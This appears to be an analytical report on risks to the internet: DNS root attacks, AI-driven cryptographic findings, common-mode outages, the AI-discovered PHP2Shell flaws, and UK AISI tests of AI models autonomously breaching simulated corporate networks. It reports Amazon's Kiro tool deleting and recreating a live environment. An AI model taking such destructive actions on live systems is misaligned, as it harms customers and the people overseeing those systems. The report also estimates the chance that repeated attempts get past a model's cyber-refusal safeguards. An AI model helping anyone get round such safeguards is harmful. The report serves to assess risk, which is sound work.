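The root server system was much smaller on 21 October 2002, when an attacker flooded all 13 root servers for a little over an hour. Several became hard to reach from large parts of the internet, but the operators knew of no user who had noticed an error. Attacks on 30 November and 1 December 2015 lasted about two hours and 40 minutes and an hour, respectively. Some root servers received around five million queries a second each, far above their normal load. Some server sites were overwhelmed, but again the operators knew of no errors visible to users. Moura, Schmidt and colleagues found in *Anycast vs.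 DDoS* (2016) that servers for the Dutch .nl domain also lost traffic, apparently because they shared a data centre with a root site under attack.

People hardly notice such attacks because resolvers store answers. A resolver can reuse the root's record of where to find .com for 48 hours before it has to query the root again. If every copy of the root stopped answering at once, and the ages of the stored .com records were spread evenly between zero and 48 hours, a quarter of resolvers would lose their record within 12 hours. For a quarter of users to lose .com for a full day, the outage would have to last about 36 hours.

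That is a simplified case. Some resolvers discard records early and would fail sooner, while others keep a full copy of the root or use expired answers in an emergency. Still, the attacker would have to keep about 2,000 sites run by 12 separate organizations offline for a day and a half. Flooding the servers for .com, or for one large company, would be easier and hurt more people sooner.

### Why a bad root file would be worse

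The copies protect against the loss of servers but not against errors in the data, because they all hold the same file. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the naming system, approves changes to the root, and the American company Verisign produces the file and distributes it to the operators. If that file listed the wrong servers for .com, every copy would soon give out the wrong answer.

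Data stored by resolvers would then prolong the damage. In October 2009, a faulty script at Sweden's registry left a dot off the end of names in the .se file and made some 900,000 Swedish domains unreachable. The registry published a corrected file in about an hour, but resolvers that had stored the bad data could go on using it for up to a day unless their operators cleared it by hand. A serious error in the root could persist in the same way for up to two days.

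Digital signatures reduce this risk. Under DNSSEC, Verisign signs the root's contents with a key that ICANN has approved using a master key, and resolvers that check signatures will reject anything altered after signing. But a false entry added before signing would still get a valid signature, so Verisign and ICANN check each change before publishing it. ICANN also keeps the master key offline and uses it only in witnessed ceremonies. An AI attacker would have to get past the checks on changes as well as break into the computers. A successful attack would probably cause a severe outage of a day or two, or less if large resolver operators, such as Google and Cloudflare, went back to an older copy.

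### What a forged signature could do

The internet uses public-key cryptography for key exchange and digital signatures. Key exchange lets two computers with no prior contact agree on a secret, which they use to encrypt their traffic. A digital signature proves that a message came from the holder of a particular key. An attacker who could defeat key exchange could read private traffic, including traffic recorded years ago. That would be disastrous for secrecy, but web pages would still load.

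Forged signatures are more dangerous to the network itself, though usually less than people expect. An attacker with a forged TLS certificate could pose as a bank, but would first have to direct the bank's customers to the wrong computer, for instance with a false route. Forged DNSSEC records would let the attacker send people to false addresses. Forged RPKI records could make a false route look valid or a genuine one look invalid, in which case networks that check these records would drop the genuine route. Operators could deal with both kinds of forged record by no longer checking the signatures. The naming and routing systems would then be as exposed as they were before signatures were introduced, when they worked well enough for most purposes.

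Software updates are the exception. Phones, servers and routers install new code if its signature appears valid, so an attacker who forged a signature could get them to accept destructive code. The attacker would still have to deliver the file by breaking into the maker's distribution servers or intercepting downloads. Someone who did both could disable a large number of machines, and operators could not undo the damage by turning off a check.

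### The factoring records

Most digital signatures on the internet use either RSA or elliptic curves. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number, which means finding the two prime numbers that multiply to make it. The number's length is measured in bits, and longer numbers are harder to factor.

*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that the public factoring record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition reached 862 bits with the help of the company's Devin agent, and on 19 September Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 using Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and did not need a new mathematical method.

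That matters for judging the danger. The work in the best known method for factoring a large number N grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, factoring a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one, which is within reach of organisations with large data centres, as Weis also concluded. A 2048-bit number, the usual minimum for web certificates today, takes about 35 billion times as much work as the 896-bit one. The records therefore threaten old equipment that still relies on short keys, but not the 2048-bit keys that protect the root and RPKI, unless somebody finds a better method.

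### What the AI companies found

People worry that someone will find a better method of breaking public-key cryptography. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so they affect every program that uses the same algorithms, however carefully it was written. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said that the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new "post-quantum" standards from NIST, the American standards institute. NIST chose those standards to withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break both RSA and elliptic curves.

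The US National Security Agency (NSA) had already responded on 2 December by telling operators and suppliers of the country's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. In a separate statement, quoted in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026), the NSA and two other US agencies judged that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

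Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the discovery the next day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told reporters that the finding was new, valid and related to algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and thought it would remain a matter for national security agencies.

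### Which algorithm is weaker

Officials have not given details, so cryptographers are looking for clues in the NSA's list of algorithms. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography code of the Go programming language, noticed that the NSA asked operators to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, two of the larger ones, but did not single out RSA. He concluded that the 256-bit curves, including the widely used P-256, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the agencies did not mention a breakthrough in building quantum computers.

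The list is weaker evidence than it looks. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, pointed out that the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and long RSA keys, so the agency would probably have named them again even without a new attack. The cryptographer Adam Back similarly noted that the agency's approved list had left out P-256 since 2015.

Then, on 3 December, Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, thought this supported Valsorda's reading, especially because Google's own certificate business has the most work to do. He also cites Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which described a significant advance in attacks by ordinary computers on at least one widely used public-key system. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source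 he trusts that P-256 was broken. But Martin (2026), in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*, notes that Google may just be following the NSA's guidance, since the replacements Google recommends meet an older NSA standard.

These clues make a weakness in 256-bit curves the most likely explanation, but its severity is unknown. The best published attack on such a curve takes about 2^128 steps, far more than any computer can perform. If a new attack took 2^100 steps, cryptographers would call the curve broken, as Schneier warned, but nobody could use the attack to forge a certificate. Whitehouse's remarks suggest that the actual number of steps is below 2^100 but still very high.

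There is less reason to worry about RSA. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin takes the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI systems have made no progress on factoring. But Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who was briefed on the discovery, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves needs to move off them, in a post that Tsai (2026) quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. That is a sound eventual goal because quantum computers threaten both, but his advice does not show that anyone has a new attack on RSA.

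The root's master key and the RPKI records use RSA, so a weakness confined to 256-bit curves would not let anyone forge them. Such a weakness could affect .com, because Verisign moved its signatures to P-256, one of those curves, in 2023. It could also affect the many certificate authorities that use P-256.

### The separate result on lattices

Some headlines confused this discovery with an attack on certain lattice problems that Anthropic published on 30 November. Lattice problems are the kind of mathematics behind NIST's main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for key exchange and ML-DSA for signatures. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a Reuters report in which Anthropic said the result had lowered its "long-term confidence" in both standards.

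The attack needs a large quantum computer, and even with one it would be useless against the current standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from a group of outside cryptographers, explains why. The lattices have k components, each of size n. The attack's running time grows roughly as n raised to the power poly(k) × log n, where poly(k) is some polynomial in k. For a fixed k, this grows much more slowly with n than cryptographers had expected, which makes the result important in theory. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and get their extra strength by increasing k, which raises the exponent in the attack's running time.

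CIRG estimates that the new attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against the smallest versions of the two standards. The older attacks need far fewer, yet are already impractical. The group expects someone to improve the new attack soon, but it is unclear whether it will ever need fewer operations than the older ones at the sizes people use. CIRG recommends continuing the move to the new standards, since a quantum computer could break today's systems with far fewer resources. The NCSC gave the same advice, as Woollacott (2026) reports in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*.

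Earlier, in July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks with even less bearing on the live internet, since neither affected any system in use. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. The other is a new way to attack shortened versions of AES, the cipher that encrypts most traffic once two computers share a secret.

| Finding in 2026 | Weakened | Not affected |
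|---|---|---|
| HAWK and AES results, July | HAWK; AES with fewer rounds than normal | Systems in use |
| Factoring records, September | RSA keys of about 1024 bits or less | RSA keys of 2048 bits or more |
| Lattice attack, November | Long-term confidence in ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Both standards at their current sizes |
| Undisclosed weaknesses, December | Some algorithms in use, probably 256-bit curves | NIST's post-quantum standards |

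### How far the replacement has got

The move to post-quantum key exchange is well advanced. Most web servers and browsers, including Chrome and Safari, support ML-KEM, as Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. Engineers started with key exchange because an eavesdropper can record traffic now and decrypt it later, whereas nobody can use a signature forged in 2035 to impersonate a bank in 2026.

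Signatures, which protect the internet from sabotage, are therefore behind. Ryan found that software libraries were only beginning to support ML-DSA, though a few real systems already sign software and certificates with it. For the web, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) describes plans for a new, more compact post-quantum certificate, which the company expects certificate authorities to offer very early in 2027. The naming system is further from a solution. According to CircleID's *IETF 127*, engineers were still comparing candidates for post-quantum DNS signatures in November 2026 at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards.

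Even a routine change to the DNS root's signatures, replacing one RSA master key with another, takes years. ICANN published the current key in January 2025 and began signing with it on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), from Japan's domain registry, reports that the switch went as planned, though ICANN had heard of some affected systems, and that ICANN will revoke the old key in January 2027. Switching to a new algorithm would be harder, because resolvers everywhere would need software that supports it.

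Anthropic and OpenAI intend to finish moving their own systems to quantum-resistant encryption in the first half of 2027, while the NCSC still asks British organisations to move their most important systems by the end of 2030. One deadline for American national security systems falls on 1 January (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The 2030 date could be too late for some systems if the resources needed for the undisclosed attack fall quickly.

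### The danger in a hurried repair

The Chrome decision suggests that an encryption break could cause outages even if no attacker forged anything. Hurst counted 340 certificate authority certificates with P-256 keys, held by only eight companies. About 23% of the web's current certificates depend on them, or about 25% by Google's count. Certificates issued by Google account for 15.2 percentage points of Hurst's figure.

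Google gave everyone a little over three months. Nearly all the affected certificates will expire in that time anyway, and most site owners will get a replacement at their next renewal without noticing. If an easy way to forge P-256 signatures suddenly became public, browser makers would have to choose immediately whether to keep trusting certificates that anyone might fake or block them and put a full-page warning in front of roughly a quarter of the web's certified sites.

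Blocking the affected sites for a day might well count as serious global degradation, since most people use at least one of them. But browser makers would be choosing to block them, and could reverse that choice with an update. They would probably do better to leave the old certificates working for a few days while certificate authorities issued new ones, accepting some fraud to keep payments and hospitals online. Replacing web certificates, which authorities issue automatically, would be much easier than replacing signing keys built into routers, industrial machinery and other equipment that its owners rarely update.

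## Checking for shared software and cloud providers

The web certificates that share one kind of key are an example of common-mode failure, in which one fault hits many systems at once because they share software or a provider. Such a failure is the most likely way for a single fault to reach much of the world. Someone cutting cables has to sail from one to the next, and operators can filter out a false route once they spot it. By contrast, a software update comes from a supplier that customers trust and often installs automatically on all their machines within minutes.

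### Why a second supplier may not help

Suppose a bank runs its website at two hosting companies, and each fails independently on one day in a hundred. Both will be down on the same day about once in 10,000 days, or 27 years. Now suppose both companies check passwords through the same login service, which fails one day in a thousand. The bank then loses both copies of its site on about 11 days in 10,000 instead of one. Hiring a third hosting company would barely help, because all three would still go down whenever the login service failed.

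Market shares give a rough idea of how much of the world relies on the same software and cloud providers. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, put Amazon's share of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure at 29% in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft's at 20% and Google's at 13%. Cloudflare handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, according to the web survey firm W3Techs. *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Reuters figure that roughly 40% of websites use WordPress, a program for building sites. PHP, the programming language behind WordPress, runs on roughly 70% of the websites whose server-side language analysts can identify, according to *Black October* (Scribner, 2026).

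Synergy's figure measures money and the others count websites, with an abandoned blog counting as much as Wikipedia, so none of them shows what share of people would lose service in a failure. Amazon also divides its cloud into dozens of regions that are supposed to fail separately. But customers in different regions, or with different cloud companies, may still depend on the same small piece of software without knowing it.

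### Three outages without an attacker

The best evidence on how far such failures spread comes from three accidents.

| Outage | Reach | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate | 97% working again after six days |
| Amazon, 20 October 2025 | Users in more than 60 countries | About 15 hours |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | Many of the sites behind Cloudflare | About 3 hours for most traffic, nearly 6 in all |

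CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for intruders. A routine update made Falcon look for a 21st item in a list that held only 20. Falcon runs in the innermost part of Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand. Fewer than 1% of the world's Windows computers crashed, but the disruption was severe because they belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. China largely escaped because few organisations there buy from CrowdStrike.

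Amazon's outage began in northern Virginia with DynamoDB, a database that many of its other services rely on. Two copies of a program that maintained the database's DNS record were running at the same time. One overwrote a new record with an old one, and the other then deleted the old one as out of date. That left the record empty, so computers could no longer look up the database's address. Engineers restored it in under three hours. By then, the system that starts new virtual machines had lost contact with its servers, and it became overloaded trying to reconnect to them all at once. Some customers elsewhere were also affected, because a few of Amazon's worldwide functions run from Virginia. The monitoring site Downdetector received about 17 million reports about services that included Snapchat, Signal and several British banks.

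A change to a database's permissions at Cloudflare doubled the size of a file the company uses to recognise automated visitors. Cloudflare sends that file to its machines worldwide every few minutes. The software that reads the file crashed because the file exceeded a fixed size limit, which took down ChatGPT, X and many other sites. Cloudflare's engineers first suspected a huge DDoS attack, partly because the company's status page, which runs on someone else's equipment, happened to fail at the same time.

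Networks could still exchange traffic during all three outages, and none of the outages amounted to serious global degradation. Cloudflare's was too short. Amazon's came closer, but it ended within the day and the other cloud providers kept running. CrowdStrike's lasted long enough, but most people's phones and home computers kept working. However, all three outages were caused by small accidental errors, and an attacker who controlled the same update systems could choose a more destructive file and send it at a worse time.

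### How AI found two flaws in PHP

Besides a supplier's mistake, common-mode failure can come from a flaw that goes unnoticed for years in software that millions of unrelated organisations run. This happened with PHP, which assembles web pages on a server before sending them to the browser. In October 2026 PHP's maintainers fixed two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in.

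There had been signs of one flaw for years. Calif's *php2shell*, a history by the security firm that reported the flaw, traces it to a 2020 bug report about a memory problem that seemed harmless. Outside auditors found the problem again in 2024, but nobody had shown that an attacker could use it. Every available repair also had a drawback, such as breaking older websites or forcing other developers to change their add-ons. The PHP security team made decisions by consensus, and its work on a fix stalled and restarted for months, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. The PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language, later called the delay "a structural failure" and asked companies that rely on PHP to pay for security work, as Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure*.

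In the summer of 2026 OpenAI invited Calif to join Patch the Planet, its programme for securing open-source software. Calif says it started work on 30 July and made the discovery on 1 August. It had not expected to find anything critical, because every AI lab had already searched PHP with its own models. But its researchers knew of a related flaw from 2004 and asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model questions based on it. Calif reported its findings to PHP on 11 August.

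Some weeks later the security company Wiz, which Google owns, found both flaws independently. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) lists Wiz's tools as GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Wiz's own Atlas system. The accounts differ slightly on who gets credit. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits Calif with one critical flaw and Wiz with both, while PHP's advisory names researchers from Calif, Wiz and OpenAI together.

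### From secret to emergency

For the next two months, a group led by OpenAI prepared the fix in private. PHP's maintainers wrote the patches, and companies such as Cloudflare worked on protections for sites that would be slow to install them. The plan was to publish everything together on 22 October.

Rumours appeared on social media on 19 October. Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack, and copies kept circulating after the firm deleted it. Early on 21 October, according to the PHP Foundation, a software distributor called Chainguard released packages that contained the fix. Attackers could then study the fix before most PHP users had it. The foundation published the patches later that morning, a day earlier than planned.

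CERT-EU, the European Union's computer emergency team, and Britain's NCSC had already advised organisations to take systems offline rather than wait. *Urgent security fix issued* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the NCSC's advice, which applied to systems that their owners could not fix immediately. Government agencies in the Netherlands and Finland shut down websites, and the Internet Archive went offline for a time. Greig reports that hundreds of sites were offline, while Scribner reports dozens and says they were down only briefly.

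Most of the visible disruption on 21 October came from people protecting themselves. Going offline was probably the right choice for a government site that holds personal records, because a day offline does much less harm than a stolen database. It would be a poor choice for a hospital's booking system or a payment service. If the same advice had covered software that payment networks need, following it could have caused the kind of outage it was meant to prevent.

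### What attackers did with the flaws

Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patch came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the earliest attempts to 17 October and says mass activity began shortly after the patch came out. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* that by 23 October the attackers included the operators of a botnet based on Mirai, malicious software best known for hijacking cameras and home routers. Nobody had yet confirmed a successful break-in.

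SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by 26 October, decoy servers run by a laboratory in Delft had logged more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, had recorded 35 successful intrusions on his own decoys, which he had set up to be easy to attack. The security company Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn a claim that intruders had used the flaws against a European government agency. The security firm Trail of Bits had built a working attack but kept it private. Its chief executive said the attack succeeded against ordinary server configurations under normal load, so the flaws were probably more dangerous than the early failures suggested.

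Two days later CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, confirmed that attackers were exploiting both flaws and gave US agencies until that Thursday to respond, according to *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026). The same day, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had used the flaws against targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and broken into a network linked to the US government. On 23 November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported a related flaw that gave attackers a similar way in.

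These reports fit espionage and ordinary crime much better than an attempt to knock websites offline. That is somewhat reassuring, but it is better evidence of what attackers wanted than of what they could have done, since a spy who has broken into a server wants it to keep running.

### Could it have taken down 70% of the internet?

*Fortune* ran Forlini's article under a headline about a vulnerability that "could take down 70% of the internet". The 70% is a share of websites whose server language is known, so it does not include routers, cables, name servers, messaging apps or video calls. If every PHP site had gone offline on 21 October, networks would still have carried traffic to everything else.

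Wikipedia and *The Guardian* use PHP, but so do millions of small sites that few people would miss if they went down for a day. Facebook started as a PHP site in 2004 and began a major move to other software in 2020.

Counts of exposed machines are a better guide to the danger, though they differ. VirusTotal, a service that analyses malicious files, identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, or about 15%, used versions that the PHP project no longer updates. Palo Alto Networks counted 22.6 million potentially vulnerable instances. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. One address can host hundreds of sites, and a machine that runs PHP may not be open to this attack, so none of these counts shows how many websites an attacker could have destroyed.

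A destructive program that wiped even a million web servers would close shops, clinics and local government offices in many countries, and their owners would need far longer than a day to rebuild the servers. Whether this would amount to serious global degradation depends on which services those servers ran. Most large messaging and payment companies have security teams that patched within hours, so attacks on the machines still unpatched would mostly hit small organisations.

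The firewalls in Corvin's report complicate this a little, because a firewall is network equipment and intruders who control one may be able to cut off everything behind it. But 24 firewalls are far too few to disrupt the wider internet.

### What OpenAI and Calif disagree about

OpenAI presented the case as proof that AI can find dangerous flaws before criminals do, and called the resulting head start a "Defender's Window". It said that, to its knowledge, AI had found these flaws before any attacker. It has committed $1 billion to subsidise its cybersecurity tools for defenders who could not otherwise afford them.

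Calif was more modest, writing that no model could yet find every bug from simple prompts. It had used only models that anyone could buy, with no special tools, and thought that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the choice of model.

The evidence partly supports both. AI searches by several labs had missed the flaws, which suggests that Calif's questions made the difference. But Wiz found the same flaws a few weeks later, so the discovery did not depend on one researcher's memory. According to Scribner, Wiz said the flaws had gone unnoticed for more than a decade because exploiting them took complex technical work, which AI has now made easier.

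Calif's account is the more worrying one. If an expert with a publicly available model can find such a flaw in days, so can an expert who works for a hostile state. The attempt on 17 October also suggests that the defenders' lead is small. It came before the public rumours, so somebody outside the group may have learned of the flaws from a leak or found them independently.

*AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects such discoveries to "increase sharply" in the coming months. The company has proposed a five-stage procedure for handling them. Maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw and test a fix, partly by using AI models to look for ways around it. Organisations that protect many others are warned next, then governments, then more distributors and operators once the plans are settled. In the last stage, everyone gets help installing the published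 patch. OpenAI acknowledges that warning more people early increases the risk of a leak, and it has asked outsiders how to balance early notice against that risk. In the PHP case, leaks came from both a firm that found the flaws and a distributor that had early access to the fix.

### When the repair causes the outage

An urgent repair had already gone wrong at Cloudflare on 5 December 2025. Its engineers were protecting customers against a newly announced flaw in React, another widely used piece of web software, when one of their changes triggered an old bug in Cloudflare's own code. Sites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic failed for roughly 25 minutes. AI was not involved. The engineers sent the change to all of their machines at once because the system they used could not release it gradually.

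Many organisations seem to have had similar trouble in November 2026. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?*, James Lindsay lists outages at Microsoft 365, United and Delta airlines, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, Marriott and the National Security Agency, among others. Government officials said neither hostile states nor criminals were responsible. The cause appears to have been hurried patching of flaws that AI systems had found.

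This evidence is weaker than the detailed technical accounts that Amazon and Cloudflare published in 2025. The officials' explanation covers many organisations at once, and Lindsay gives no figures for how many people lost service or for how long. His colleague Adam Segal attributes many, but not all, of the outages to patching. Both describe disruption well below serious global degradation, with delayed flights and brief losses of access to bank accounts that engineers fixed quickly.

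A calculation shows why the pattern still matters. Suppose each emergency repair to very widely used software has a 1% chance of causing a major outage. With five such repairs a year, the chance of at least one major outage is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%. With 100 repairs a year, it is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The 1% is invented for the example, and the real figure could rise or fall. Engineers in a hurry test less, but AI can test a patch against far more cases than people could. The calculation shows only that finding flaws faster will cause more accidental outages unless each repair also becomes safer.

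Leaving the flaws unpatched would be worse if attackers can find them too. Lindsay thinks preventing more damaging hacks is worth a few delayed flights, and notes that by some measures ransomware and other destructive attacks have recently declined. A period of frequent small outages could therefore leave the internet sturdier, though small organisations that never install the patches will benefit less.

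These outages still count as AI-related, because AI systems found so many flaws that companies had to patch so much in one month. A forecast limited to hostile AI would leave them out.

### An AI tool with permission to delete

AI can also cause an outage more directly, when engineers give it control of a live system. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, had been involved in a 13-hour interruption the previous December. Engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it deleted and recreated the environment it was working on.

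Amazon publicly disputed the report. It said the cause was user error, specifically overly broad access permissions, and that the same thing could have happened with any other developer tool or a person working by hand. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions. Amazon later added safeguards, including a requirement that a second person review access to live systems.

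Amazon is right that the incident was small, and hardly anyone outside one region would have noticed it. Its argument about the cause is less convincing, because the permissions explain how Kiro was able to delete a live environment but not why it did so. Many companies have overly broad permissions that rarely cause trouble, because an experienced engineer hesitates before deleting something that customers are using. With a tool that does not hesitate, those permissions will cause more outages, and the tool may work on many systems at once.

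That risk would be much greater for a tool that repairs other people's computers. OpenAI has described a possible future in which software constantly scans the whole internet for vulnerable sites and either alerts their owners or patches the sites itself. Such software could reach the machines that nobody updates, which is the hardest part of the PHP problem. But it would also be a new shared component with access to millions of servers, and one bad patch could break them all on the same day.

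The usual protection is to release a change to a few machines, check that they still work, and then continue in larger batches. CrowdStrike adopted this method for the kind of update that caused its 2024 outage. But if the change fixes a security flaw, attackers can study the first batch, work out the flaw, and exploit it on machines still waiting for the fix. A faster release gives them less time to do this, but it also gives engineers less chance to catch a mistake before it reaches everyone.

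## Measuring what AI attackers and defenders can do

Finding a flaw, as Calif and Wiz did in PHP, is only the start of an attack. To shut down a telecom operator, an attacker must also get into its network, move from machine to machine, take over an administrator's account and stay hidden long enough to do damage. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, runs the best public tests of whether AI can do this alone. It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and has AI models attack them.

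### From a weak network to a hardened one

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a test network modeled on a small, weakly defended office. Taking it over fully requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. A second test network, "Cooling Tower", adds industrial control systems. Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but it got stuck in the ordinary computing part before it reached the industrial equipment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version completed both tests a month later.

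AISI then spent five months on a much harder network, Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. The network represents a fictional company that does secret commercial research. Its office, management and research systems are separate, administrators work from a dedicated computer, and security software monitors for intruders. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted way through. Each model starts with a network connection but no account, and has to gain administrative control of the research systems.

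| Network | Model | Successful runs | Median cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | – |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | Newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | – |
| Cooling Tower, May 2026 | Newer Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | – |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | $429 |
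| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the model Calif used to find the PHP flaw, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

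The model succeeded in all 12 runs, but its true success rate could be below 100%. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12. The difference between 78% and 100% hardly matters to an attacker who can try again for $168.

AISI has repeatedly underestimated how fast these abilities grow. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling in a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, or an almost sixfold rise in a year. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, though AISI could not tell whether the pace would last. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI increasingly sees hacking skill as a by-product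 of general progress in programming and independent work. If so, a company can't prevent its models from gaining this skill just by not training them to hack.

### What made Zero Energy easier

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the conditions that helped the models. AISI had turned off the safeguards that make them refuse hacking tasks. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was also off, because it did not run well in the simulation, and the machines lacked patches from September 2026 onward. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outer machines. The test is therefore a better measure of what a model can do once it has some access than of whether it can get in from outside.

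In other ways, a real company could be easier to attack than Zero Energy, which had no careless employees or forgotten old servers. AISI also did not measure how much better the models would do with a skilled person guiding them.

The biggest gap is that nobody was defending the network. The protective software could block some actions automatically, but no person or AI system investigated the alerts. How much a live team would have helped depends on the team. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes authorised break-ins by the American cybersecurity agency at two real organisations. Its testers took over central Windows systems at both. One security team spotted and contained the initial intrusion, while the other noticed nothing. Two organisations are too few to estimate a detection rate, but they show that having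 a security team does not guarantee detection.

### Getting hold of a capable model

Most people can use Astra only with its safeguards on. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests that try to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. The real chance is probably lower, because similar tricks tend to fail together and OpenAI restricts accounts that look risky. A 15-hour attack would also need the model to keep helping throughout.

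Safeguards of this kind cannot protect against open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company watching. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), considers these models a bigger threat than people who get past the safeguards. Lohn thinks Chinese open models can now do what Mythos could do in April, according to *¿Estamos siendo testigos realmente de un apocalipsis cibernético?* (Lohn and Rothman, 2026), an interview published in Spanish.

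The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* puts open models about seven months behind frontier models on The Last Ones. It also gives AISI's figures for the cost of one long attempt at a range: about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. If that lag holds, an open model would be able to solve Zero Energy around June 2027. This is a rough guess, because AISI has warned that earlier gaps do not predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps.

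### Flaws in real software

AISI's networks are simulations, so tests on software that people use are a useful check. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let anyone crash a machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. This matters for the internet's own equipment because many firewalls run OpenBSD. When Anthropic published its findings, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws.

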